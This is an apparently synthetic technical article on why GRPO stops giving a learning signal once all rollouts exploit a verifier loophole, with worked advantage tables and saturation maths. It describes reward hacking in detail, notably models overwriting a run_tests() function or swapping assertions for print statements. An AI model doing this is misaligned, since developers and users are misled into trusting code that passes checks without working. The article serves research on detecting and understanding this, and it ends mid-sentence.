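# How group-relative policy optimization loses its learning signal once every rollout exploits the same loophole

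## Background: automatic checkers, group-relative advantages and reward hacking

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for training large language models. It samples several answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Developers use it mostly where a program can do the scoring, for instance by comparing a mathematics answer with a known solution or running code against a set of tests. During training, a model sometimes finds a gap in such a program and produces an answer that passes the check without doing the task. Once every sampled answer passes this way, all the scores equal the group's average, so the reward no longer changes the model, and it keeps using the exploit.

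### Training against a verifier

The general method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Nathan Lambert and colleagues named it in *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Earlier methods scored answers with a reward model, a second neural network that learns from people's preferences between answers. *Tulu 3* kept the training objective but replaced the reward model with a checking function, the verifier. A response earned 10 points if it passed the check and 0 if not. For grade-school arithmetic problems, the function extracted the last number in the response and compared it with the known answer.

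Each round of training starts with a prompt. The current model, or policy, generates several complete answers, called rollouts, by sampling from the probabilities it assigns to text. The verifier gives each rollout a reward, usually 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. An optimizer then adjusts the model's weights, which *ReSyn* (2026) describes as making rewarded solutions more likely and incorrect ones less likely. The next round samples from the adjusted model.

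A policy-gradient update adjusts the probabilities of single tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model writes one at a time. For each rollout, it finds the change in the weights that would most increase the log-probability of the text, then takes a small step in that direction, multiplied by a number called the advantage. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of good answers makes the same kind of update with every advantage set to one. In reinforcement learning the advantage varies. A positive advantage makes the rollout more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and a rollout with an advantage of zero contributes nothing to the update. The verifier therefore affects learning only through the advantages.

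### Why GRPO compares rollouts with each other

The raw reward would make a poor advantage because it isn't adjusted for the prompt's difficulty. Most algorithms subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward the model would have earned anyway. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that *Tulu 3* used, gets its baseline from a value model, a separate network trained alongside the policy to predict the reward from the text so far.

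In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, Zhihong Shao and colleagues gave two reasons for dropping the value model. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a heavy burden of memory and computation. And since the reward usually arrives only at the last token, it is hard to train a value model that is accurate at every earlier one. GRPO takes the average reward of the group as its baseline instead. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r, the advantage of rollout i is

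Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the rollout gets the same Aᵢ. In practice the denominator often includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero, as in the version that He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, write down. A variant called Dr. GRPO keeps the subtraction and leaves out the division.

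*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and still scored them with a learned reward model. This training raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. GRPO has since become a leading algorithm for RLVR, where the rewards are mostly ones and zeros, so the arithmetic is easy to do by hand.

If the verifier accepts three of the eight rollouts in a coding prompt's group, the mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Each passing rollout scores 0.625 above the mean, and each failing one scores 0.375 below it. The average squared deviation is (3 × 0.625² + 5 × 0.375²) / 8, or about 0.234, so the standard deviation is about 0.484.

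| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage | Direct effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.77 | less likely |
| 2 | 1 | +0.625 | +1.29 | more likely |
| 3 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.77 | less likely |
| 4 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.77 | less likely |
| 5 | 1 | +0.625 | +1.29 | more likely |
| 6 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.77 | less likely |
| 7 | 1 | +0.625 | +1.29 | more likely |
| 8 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.77 | less likely |

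The advantages sum to zero because the group's mean reward is subtracted from each reward. Software that divides by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation gives 1.21 and −0.72 instead, which changes only the size of the step. All the rollouts share one set of weights, so the update also changes the probabilities of answers that weren't sampled. A new answer that resembles rollouts 2, 5 and 7 will usually become more likely too.

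GRPO learns only from how rewards differ within a group, so their absolute level has no effect. If a pass earned 10 points instead of 1, the mean and standard deviation would both grow tenfold and the eight advantages would stay the same. If every rollout earned an extra half point for tidy formatting, subtracting the mean would remove it. With a value model, identical rewards can still produce a learning signal. If the model predicted 0.9 for a prompt and all eight rollouts passed, each would have an advantage of 0.1, at least until the prediction rose to 1.

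### The clip and the KL penalty

The full GRPO objective wraps the advantage in two safeguards. For each token the optimizer maximizes

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) − β KL

and it averages this quantity over the tokens of each rollout and then over the group. The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model sampled the rollout. It starts at 1 and drifts if the optimizer takes several steps on the same batch. The clip limits what that drift can earn. With ε at 0.2, a token that had a probability of 0.10 at sampling and sits in a rollout with a positive advantage adds nothing further to the objective once its probability passes 0.12. In a rollout with a negative advantage, the push downward stops at 0.08. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so ρ stayed at 1 and the clip had no work to do.

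The second safeguard, the KL penalty, is optional. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began, and the weight β sets the penalty's strength. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence at each token as x − log x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The estimate is zero where the two models agree and positive everywhere else. For example, if the policy gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the reference model gives it 0.25, the estimate is about 0.19. PPO implementations had usually subtracted the penalty from the reward. GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term, so the penalty has its own gradient and doesn't affect the comparison between rollouts.

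The usual choice of β has changed. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04, and *Tulu 3* found with PPO that models that drifted further from their starting point tended to have lower average scores across benchmarks. But the *TRL documentation*, the manual for Hugging Face's widely used training library, gives a default of zero and describes leaving the penalty out as common practice, because several studies had found that GRPO works without it. Those studies trained on ordinary reasoning problems, so they are evidence about whether a model needs the penalty to learn from a sound verifier, but they provide very little evidence about what the penalty does when the verifier can be exploited.

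### Reward hacking

Such an update improves a model only to the extent that passing the verifier means succeeding at the task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of coding agents, defines reward hacking as earning high reward without completing the intended task, and points out that training reinforces this behavior just as it would a real solution. Skalse and colleagues (2022) give a formal definition, which *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) restates. It compares a proxy reward, which is used in training, with a true reward, which expresses what the designer wanted. The pair is hackable if some switch from one policy to another raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward.

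That definition compares whole policies, but counting hacks within a group requires one that applies to individual responses. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) defines a hack as an incorrect response that the verifier accepts. This definition doesn't depend on intent, so a wrong program that passes incomplete tests by luck counts as a hack, as does one that disables the tests.

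*Steering RL Training*, an Alignment Forum post of December 2025, describes a very clean case of the second sort. The experiment used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. A typical prompt asks for the median of two sorted arrays and ends with the statement that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()". The environment defined that function, with all the test cases inside it. In the version with the loophole, which the prompt did not mention, a model could replace this function by writing its own with the same name, and the reward then depended on the replacement.

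Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of its responses. After training, it hacked in about 79 percent of its responses on held-out problems, where the experimenters varied the name of the test function to rule out simple memorization. Some of the model's replacement functions returned immediately without testing anything. Others printed the test values instead of comparing them, or checked a few cases against answers the model had hard-coded. A control model trained on the same problems without the loophole hacked about 0 percent of the time, so the behavior came from the reward and not from a misreading of the prompt.

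Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, saw the same exploit in two other small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Their reward was 0.5 for code that compiles and a further 3 for passing every test, and the models ended up replacing the assertions in the test function with print statements that could not fail. Both teams opened the loophole on purpose so that they could tell hacks from genuine solutions and count them. Wu and Tang say that write access to the evaluator is not typical of production systems. The two experiments are good evidence that GRPO reinforces an exploit within the model's reach, but they don't show how often real verifiers contain one.

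Less contrived gaps are easy to find, though. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) looks for defects in verifiers before training starts. Its examples include a checker that runs only the tests the model can see and one that takes printed output as proof of correctness. In the software repositories that *Coding or Cheating?* examines, an agent can delete tests or exit early with a success code. If the environment was carelessly prepared, the agent can also copy the official fix from the project's later history. Moya and colleagues cite experiments outside coding, on inductive reasoning, in which the model had to infer a general rule from labeled examples. It often just listed the label of each example, and the verifier accepted the list because it checked only the labels.

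### Correct, hacked and rejected responses

Moya and colleagues sort every possible response to a prompt into correct responses, hacks (wrong responses that the verifier accepts) and rejected responses. This assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response. Real checkers sometimes do, but that matters little for studying hacks. Two numbers describe the policy. The acceptance rate p is the probability that the verifier accepts a rollout, whether it is correct or a hack. The hacked share q is the fraction of accepted rollouts that are hacks. A rollout is therefore a hack with probability pq and correct with probability p(1 − q).

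The trained model in *Steering RL Training* gives an idea of how high p and q can get. Hacks made up 79 percent of its responses. Another 14 percent or so solved the problem but also overwrote the test function, and the definition above counts these as correct. If the verifier accepted both groups, p was at least 0.93, and q was between 0.79 and 0.85, depending on how many of the remaining 7 percent it accepted.

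Expected reward in RLVR is the pass rate p, averaged over prompts. As Moya and colleagues note, it does not depend on q, the share of passes that are hacks, so a policy that solves 90 percent of its problems and one that hacks 90 percent of them score the same on the only measure the training uses. Suppose that in the group of eight, rollouts 2 and 5 overwrote the test function, rollout 7 solved the problem, and the other five were honest attempts that contained a bug. In this sample p is 3/8 and q is 2/3. All three passes receive an advantage of +1.29, and each of the five failures receives −0.77. The update strengthens the exploit and the real solution by the same amount per rollout, but there are two rollouts of the exploit and one of the solution.

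As long as some rollouts fail, rewards within the group still differ and the update still changes the policy, though partly in the wrong direction. Many rounds of such updates can raise the acceptance rate close to 1. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), which trains models against executable policy rules, rewards based only on the final outcome saturated within a few steps and left little signal for training after that. What happens when all eight rollouts pass, rather than three, and all of them overwrite the test function?

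## Why a group of equal rewards gives no gradient, and how common such groups are

When all eight rollouts overwrite the test function and pass, each earns a reward of 1, so the group's mean is also 1. Dr. GRPO uses the reward minus the mean as the advantage, without further scaling, so every rollout's advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. The advantages are also zero when all eight rollouts fail, because the rewards and their mean are all 0.

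GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which is also zero when the rewards are equal. The result would be 0/0, which is undefined. One way to avoid this is to add a tiny constant ε to the denominator. He and colleagues show that when every rollout in a group has the same reward c, the advantage is (c − c) / (0 + ε), which is exactly 0 however small ε is. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) omits the constant and sets the advantages to zero by convention. Either way, all eight advantages are zero, as in Dr. GRPO.

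### From zero advantages to a zero update

Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to response y, and ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights increases a quantity fastest. If the optimizer makes one update per batch, a group's contribution is

g = (1/G) Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ)

When every Aᵢ is zero, the sum is zero whatever the rollouts contain. Taking several steps on the same batch doesn't change this. *ExTra* (2026) proves it for the clipped objective, because each token contributes the smaller of ρ × 0 and clip(ρ) × 0, which is 0 for any ratio ρ. The only gradient left is that of the KL penalty, if the run has one.

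*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates this case by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only on 190 problems from the MATH benchmark that the model had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. The advantages vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

A formula for groups of every composition comes from Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If k of the G rollouts pass, the GRPO update is exactly

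g = σ (s₊ − s₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Here s₊ is the average of ∇log π over the passing rollouts, and s₋ is the same average over the failing ones. σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.484 for three passes out of eight, as in the earlier worked example. Dr. GRPO uses σ² instead of σ. Both methods therefore move the policy away from the failing rollouts and towards the passing ones, by an amount that depends on how evenly the group splits. When k is 8, there are no failing rollouts and σ is zero.

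This calculation uses only the rewards. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, seven overwrite the test function and one solves the problem. The verifier passes all eight, so their rewards are equal, and the update is zero and does not favor the real solution.

### How often a group is unanimous

If the model samples its rollouts independently, the chance that all G of them pass is p multiplied by itself G times, and the chance that all of them fail is the same expression with 1 − p. The two cases can't happen together, so

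P(unanimous) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

The table gives this probability for groups of 8, a common choice, and for groups of 64, the size that *DeepSeekMath* used.

| Acceptance rate p | Unanimous, G = 8 | Unanimous, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | practically 0% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 53% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 94% |

Larger groups help a great deal at p = 0.9 but very little at p = 0.999. At 0.999, a trainer would need to sample about 125 groups of eight, or 1,000 rollouts, to get one group that contains a failure. Bay and Yearick point out that at p = 1, all rewards in a group are equal regardless of its size.

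The formula applies to a single prompt. Real training sets mix prompts with different acceptance rates, which produces more unanimous groups than the formula predicts from the average p. If an exploit works almost every time on half of the prompts, p might be 0.99 there and 0.5 on the other half, for an average of 0.745. With G = 8, the formula gives 9.5 percent for that average. The true share is about 46.5 percent, the average of 92.3 percent for the first half and 0.8 percent for the second.

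Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that the error always goes in this direction. Plotted against p, the formula gives a U-shaped curve. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an upward-bending curve's values at several points is at least as large as its value at the average point. The formula's value at the average p is therefore a lower bound on the share of unanimous groups. The bound is exact only if all prompts have the same p or if G = 1, where the curve is flat.

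Applying the formula to the average p can greatly underestimate the share of groups with equal rewards. Nie and colleagues estimated p for each prompt when Qwen3.5-9B began training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, with only two rollouts per group. The model failed every attempt at 57.5 percent of the prompts and succeeded on every attempt at 22.5 percent. Its average p was 0.325, for which the formula gives a share of 56 percent, but the measured share was 90 percent.

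The same inequality gives a rough figure for the hacked model in *Steering RL Training*. If the average acceptance rate is at least 0.93, as estimated earlier, at least 56 percent of groups would be unanimous with G = 8, however the rate varies across prompts. This figure is calculated from the trained model's behavior on held-out problems, not from rates logged during training.

The formula's other assumption, independent sampling, seems to hold up well. Bay and Yearick used the Big-Math dataset, in which Llama-3.1-8B had attempted each of 215,608 mathematics problems 64 times. The formula predicts equal rewards in 44 percent of groups of eight, and drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts gives 43 percent. The formula predicts 59 percent for groups of four and 17 percent for groups of 64. On 11.2 percent of the problems, all 64 attempts succeeded or all 64 failed, and Bay and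 Yearick treat these problems as giving no gradient at any group size. That is probably a little too pessimistic, since a problem with a true success rate of 0.99 has a better than even chance of 64 successes in 64 attempts.

### Why a different baseline would not restore the signal

Part of the signal loss comes from comparing rollouts within a group. GRPO subtracts the group's own mean reward, so a sampled group with equal rewards gives an update of exactly zero. But the gradient of the expected reward also shrinks as p approaches 1 under every baseline, so switching to another baseline would not preserve the signal.

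To see why, consider one prompt with rewards of 0 and 1. The expected reward is p, so the ideal update follows ∇p. Suppose the trainer subtracts some fixed number b from every reward. Averaged over all the responses the policy could write, the update is

Σ π(y) (r(y) − b) ∇log π(y) = ∇p − b ∇Σ π(y) = ∇p

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, work through the step that removes the baseline b from the expected gradient. The probabilities of all possible responses always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. A good baseline makes the individual updates less noisy without changing their average.

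This qualifies the earlier example of a value model that gave eight passing rollouts an advantage of 0.1 each. If p was already 1, each update would make whichever answers were sampled somewhat more likely, but the updates would average to zero over repeated sampling.

How small ∇p becomes depends on the network, but a toy policy with one parameter θ shows the pattern. If the probability of passing is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), the slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p). The slope is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9, about 0.01 at p = 0.99 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999, which is about a 250th of the maximum.

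In the toy policy, most groups can give an update of exactly zero even though the true gradient is small but not zero. Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the group mean from a rollout's reward gives (G − 1)/G times the difference between that reward and the average of the others. Using that difference gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, so the Dr. GRPO update averages to 7/8 of ∇p when G is 8. At p = 0.99, about 92 percent of the groups contribute nothing. The other 8 percent, nearly all with seven passes and one failure, each give an update roughly eleven times the size of the true gradient. The zeros make the signal rarer and more erratic without biasing its direction, and its average is small because ∇p is small. GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the rare updates, but the average over all groups still goes to zero as p approaches 1.

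For real language models, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved an upper limit on the gradient. For a single prompt,

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 L γ · std^(2/3)

where V is the expected reward, L the maximum length of a response, γ a measure of how strongly the weights affect the network's outputs, and std the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own responses. For rewards of 0 and 1, std is √(p(1 − p)). The limit is loose. Between p = 0.5 and p = 0.999 it falls only about sixfold, if γ stays the same. It still goes to zero with std, and the theorem holds whether the expected reward is high or low. A matching result covers PPO, which does not compare rollouts within a group.

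Razin and colleagues studied models stuck at low reward. In three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined, many inputs had a low average reward with almost no variation, and reinforcement learning barely improved the reward on those inputs. They expect this to happen, for example, when training tries to reverse something the model already does, because nearly everything it writes then earns about the same reward. They used the Adam optimizer, but it did not solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch and inputs with varied rewards still contributed far more to each update.

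In a saturated exploit, unlike in their cases, the verifier's reward is already at its maximum, so a vanishing gradient is correct for the objective being optimized. The reward is low only by the designer's measure, which isn't part of the calculation. An unbiased estimate of the gradient of the verifier's reward therefore can't lead the policy out of the exploit, whatever baseline the trainer chooses.

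### Rates in ordinary training runs

Several teams have counted unanimous groups during training. Nie and colleagues logged 800 groups over 200 training steps on GSM8K. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) did the same for 16,882 steps on MATH in *EP-GRPO*, whose main experiments use Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. He and colleagues trained six Qwen2.5 models on 500 MATH problems of intermediate difficulty. Gupta's student report, *Where RLOO Stops on Countdown*, used puzzles in which the model must reach a target number from three or four given numbers. Her runs used RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the others.

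| Run | G | Unanimous groups | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues: Qwen3.5-9B, GSM8K | 4 | 69.25% | 54.75% all-fail, 14.5% all-pass |
| Yu and colleagues: standard GRPO, MATH | 8 | 58.8% | 53.6% early, 61.0% midway, 61.8% late |
| He and colleagues: Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 14B, MATH | 8 | 28–45% | lowest for the 14B model, highest for the 0.5B model |
| Gupta: Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 8 | about 28% | mostly all-wrong at first, mostly all-correct by the end |

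These are ordinary mathematics runs without known hacks. They show that unanimous groups are common even with a sound checker, but we can't infer from them how common all-hack groups are in a run with a loophole.

In most of the unanimous groups that Nie and colleagues counted, every rollout failed. The same was true for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in the study by He and colleagues, where 24.8 percent of groups were all wrong and 15.2 percent all correct. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 35 percent of the prompts in two mathematics runs, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, gave no signal because every rollout failed. Groups saturated by an exploit would be among those where every rollout passed, which were the smaller share of unanimous groups in these runs.

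The overall share of groups with equal rewards can stay steady while those groups shift from all wrong to all correct. In Gupta's puzzle experiment, a wrong answer in the right format earned a reward of 0.1 and a correct answer earned 1. At the first step, 27 percent of all groups consisted entirely of well-formatted wrong answers. After 100 steps, 24 percent consisted entirely of correct answers. The share of groups with equal rewards stayed near 28 percent throughout. It could have stayed just as steady if the model had learned to exploit a loophole instead of solving the puzzles.

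If training pushes acceptance rates towards 0 or 1, the formula predicts an upward trend like the one Yu and colleagues logged, though their percentages combine the two kinds of group. Bay and Yearick reproduced such a rise in a simulation that trained 6,000 copies of the one-number policy described above, with starting values of p taken from Big-Math. The share of unanimous groups climbed towards 100 percent as the simulated prompts approached p = 1, and it matched the formula almost perfectly at every step. The simulation is too simple to show how fast the share would rise in a language model, where every update to one prompt also affects the others.

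A prompt that produces a unanimous group can still produce a mixed one later. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 901 prompts through five GRPO runs of 120 steps each, in which the trainer discarded unanimous groups. The trainer discarded 68.2 percent of the groups from prompts labeled "unlearnable", compared with 53.2 percent for "learnable" prompts and 21.3 percent for easy ones. Still, each of the 156 "unlearnable" prompts produced at least one mixed group across the five runs.

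### The Advantage Collapse Rate

He and colleagues turned the count into a diagnostic, the Advantage Collapse Rate (ACR), which is the fraction of groups in a training batch whose rewards have a standard deviation below a small threshold, typically one millionth. The trainer already computes the standard deviations, so measuring the ACR adds almost no computation. The 28–45 percent figures in the table are the average ACRs for each model.

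To test whether the ACR predicts the outcome of training, they compared 245 configurations that combined five model sizes, seven levels of problem difficulty and seven group sizes. The average ACR over the first 100 steps explained 61.7 percent of the variance in final accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem test set (R² = 0.617). The fitted line was

final accuracy = 51.4 − 29.6 × ACR

with accuracy in percent, so a run with an early ACR of 0.5 would end about nine points below one with an ACR of 0.2.

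This makes the ACR a useful warning sign, but the correlation doesn't show how much of the poor accuracy the unanimous groups caused. A small model on hard problems will have both many all-fail groups and a low final score because it is weak. Zhang and colleagues report a similar correlation, of −0.86, between the share of all-fail problems and relative test performance, which doesn't establish how much the all-fail problems contributed either.

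Nie and colleagues come closer to isolating the cause by comparing group sizes. With four rollouts per group, 200 steps of training raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K only from 25.5 to 28.4 percent. With eight, the model reached 81.7 percent. This fits the explanation because larger groups are less often unanimous, but the run with eight rollouts also accumulated gradients over more batches and had a shorter response limit. Each team also proposes a way to give unanimous groups a nonzero advantage, one called AVSPO and the other the Sign advantage.

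A more basic limitation of the ACR for exploit saturation is that it treats an all-fail group, a group of eight correct solutions and a group of eight hacks alike. These experiments also measured accuracy with sound tests, so the fitted line gives no information about a run in which rollouts pass the tests without solving the problem.

### When losing the signal is harmless

Mishra and colleagues do not regard these zeros as a defect and describe GRPO as a "natural curriculum". The model has nothing more to learn from a problem it always solves, and a problem it never solves gives it no success to learn from yet. The update therefore comes entirely from prompts it solves only some of the time. As the model improves, the update shifts to harder prompts, and nobody has to sort the problems by difficulty in advance.

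*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method called Pilot-Commit, which is based on this idea. The model first writes a pilot set of 8 to 32 rollouts for each prompt. If more than 75 percent or fewer than 12.5 percent of them pass, the trainer skips the prompt for now. The remaining rollouts go to the other prompts. The limits are lopsided because a hard prompt that the model occasionally solves is likely to become more informative, while one it nearly always solves is likely to become less so.

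On mathematics problems, standard GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many rollouts as Pilot-Commit to reach the same accuracy when using 64 or 128 rollouts per prompt, and 1.0 to 1.4 times as many when using 16. So when the checker is sound, a trainer can ignore many of the low-signal prompts and lose little or nothing.

Pilot-Commit also removes a prompt from later passes through the data if every pilot rollout succeeds, on the grounds that the model has solved it. That inference depends on the verifier, because the trainer measures only the acceptance rate p, which can be 1 either because the model always solves the problem or because it always overwrites the test function. The missing gradient does no harm in the first case. In the second, a real solution would be better than the hack but would earn the same reward, so the trainer drops a prompt the model may never have solved.

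When the verifier has a loophole, the curriculum selects for the wrong behavior. The prompts that still supply a gradient are those on which some rollouts pass and others fail, either through an honest mistake or a failed exploit. The update favors whatever passes, so if most of the passes are hacks, the remaining training reinforces hacking on the prompts where the model does not yet hack reliably.

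## How GRPO and Dr. GRPO weight the last rollouts that do not exploit the loophole

Shortly before an exploit saturates, most groups of eight rollouts contain only hacks, and most of the others contain seven hacks and one failed honest attempt. These few mixed groups produce nearly all of the remaining gradient. How much an update lowers the probability of the failed attempt depends on how the algorithm scales the advantages, which GRPO and Dr. GRPO do differently.

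### The two divisions that Dr. GRPO removes

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that two divisions in the GRPO objective bias the update. They removed both and called the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right".

GRPO averages over the tokens of each rollout, so each token's weight is the advantage divided by the number of tokens in the rollout. This favors brevity among correct answers, because short ones are reinforced more strongly per token. It also makes the model drift towards long wrong answers, because they are penalized less per token than short ones. Dr. GRPO instead divides every rollout by the same constant, such as the maximum response length.

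The other is the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The standard deviation is small when nearly all rollouts pass or nearly all fail, so dividing by it gives very easy and very hard prompts extra weight. Rescaling advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but it is usually done over a whole batch, which divides every prompt's advantages by the same number.

Without both divisions, Dr. GRPO's update is an ordinary policy gradient with the group's mean reward as the baseline. Liu and colleagues point out that this update matches RLOO's up to the constant factor (G − 1)/G. A slightly different learning rate would cancel that factor, so results for RLOO are also informative about Dr. GRPO.

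They tested the change by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Responses grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward gains had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test benchmarks. This is evidence about response length on ordinary problems, since the experiment did not involve a known exploit. They also left out the KL penalty, reasoning that a rule-based verifier, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate however far the policy drifts, but that assumption fails when the verifier has a loophole.

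Despite its name, the baseline that Nie and colleagues label DrGRPO divides by the group's standard deviation whenever the group is mixed. Its GSM8K results, given earlier, therefore provide no evidence about what happens when a trainer drops that division.

### Advantages as hacks fill a group

Suppose every rollout is either a hack that passes or an honest attempt that fails, and k of the G rollouts are hacks. Li and colleagues give the GRPO advantage as √((G − k)/k) for each hack and −√(k/(G − k)) for each failure. The Dr. GRPO advantages are 1 − k/G for each hack and −k/G for each failure. The table shows the advantages under both methods for groups of eight.

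| Hacks in the group | GRPO: each hack | GRPO: each failed attempt | Dr. GRPO: each hack | Dr. GRPO: each failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.500 | −0.500 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | none left | 0 | none left |

With seven hacks, the one failure gets an advantage of −2.65 under GRPO (about −2.47 in software that divides by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation) and −0.875 under Dr. GRPO. At the start of training, GRPO's division by the standard deviation favors the exploit, because a single hack among seven failures gets +2.65 under GRPO and +0.875 under Dr. GRPO.

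Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards can't change an advantage's sign, so GRPO and Dr. GRPO always agree on which rollouts to make more likely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) attributes much reward hacking to advantages with the wrong sign. It studies learned reward models, where a small error can turn a negative advantage into a positive one. In the group with seven hacks, a sound verifier would reject all eight rollouts, and every advantage would be zero. The entire update therefore comes from the loophole, and neither way of scaling the advantages corrects it.

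GRPO's division by length complicates the comparison. Suppose each of the seven hacks is 250 tokens long and the failed attempt is 1,000. Under Dr. GRPO, the downward weight on each token of the failure is seven times the upward weight on each token of a hack. Under GRPO it is only 1.75 times, because the longer response spreads its advantage over more tokens. The length division therefore somewhat reduces the downward weight on each token of a long failed attempt, which works against the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. The calculations below ignore length and treat each rollout as a single choice.

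### Why hard prompts lose honest attempts first

A rollout that does not exploit the loophole loses probability directly only when it fails, because a correct solution gets the same advantage as the exploiting rollouts in its group, and that advantage is never negative.

Honest attempts therefore disappear at a rate that depends on how often they succeed. Li and colleagues show that when rewards are binary, a response type's average advantage is proportional to its pass rate minus the overall acceptance rate p. Under Dr. GRPO, the constant of proportionality is (G − 1)/G.

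Suppose seven eighths of the rollouts are hacks that always pass and the rest are honest attempts. On a hard prompt where 20 percent of honest attempts succeed, the overall pass rate p is 0.9, and an honest attempt has an average advantage of 7/8 × (0.2 − 0.9), or about −0.61. On an easy prompt where 90 percent succeed, p is 0.9875 and the average advantage is about −0.08. The average penalty for an honest attempt is eight times as large on the hard prompt, which fits the finding from recorded runs that exploits became established only on hard prompts.

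A high success rate among honest attempts delays their disappearance but does not prevent it. Li and colleagues prove that if an exploit always earns its reward and honest attempts sometimes fail, the average update eventually drives the exploit's probability to 1, whichever was more common at the start. The proof covers GRPO and Dr. GRPO. It assumes a policy that chooses among three actions, each with its own adjustable score, and leaves out sampling noise, so it does not predict how long a language model would take.

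Their numerical example shows that the early stages can be misleading. The policy started with 45 percent honest attempts, 5 percent exploits and 50 percent responses that never earned anything. Honest attempts succeeded 91 percent of the time, and a tenth of both honest attempts and exploits earned a double reward. Honest attempts gained probability at first because they did much better than the responses that earned nothing. Once those responses had become rare, the exploit took over because it was slightly more reliable than an honest attempt. Its probability reached 99 percent after 10,235 updates under GRPO and 22,445 under Dr. GRPO.

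### How fast the last failures disappear

The results below are derived by hand, not measured. They describe the approach to saturation in the simplest case, in which a hack always passes and an honest attempt always fails.

We again use the one-parameter policy from the earlier discussion of baselines, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), where p is the probability of hacking and θ is its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). This is a softmax policy with two outcomes.

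The gradient of the log-probability with respect to θ is 1 − p for a hack and −p for a failure, a difference of 1. In Bay and Yearick's formula, a group's update is this difference times σ under GRPO and times σ² under Dr. GRPO, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With a learning rate of 1, each group therefore raises θ by σ or σ², respectively.

When p is close to 1, a group contains exactly one failure with a probability of about G(1 − p), and groups with more failures are rare enough to ignore. The standard deviation of a group with one failure is √(G − 1)/G. Multiplying the chance of such a group by the size of its update gives the average growth of θ per update:

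GRPO: √(G − 1) × (1 − p)

Dr. GRPO: ((G − 1)/G) × (1 − p)

For groups of eight, the rates are 2.65(1 − p) for GRPO and 0.875(1 − p) for Dr. GRPO, so GRPO removes the remaining failures about three times as fast. For groups of 64, the ratio is about eight, as long as a group seldom contains more than one failure. Giving the policy a separate parameter for each outcome would double both rates.

Both rates contain the factor 1 − p, which is the share of failures still left. The fewer failures there are, the more slowly training removes them. Write f for this share and c for the constant in front of it, 2.65 or 0.875. Near saturation f is about e^(−θ), so it shrinks at a rate of c × f², and 1/f grows by about c with each update. The resulting times, again with a learning rate of 1, are:

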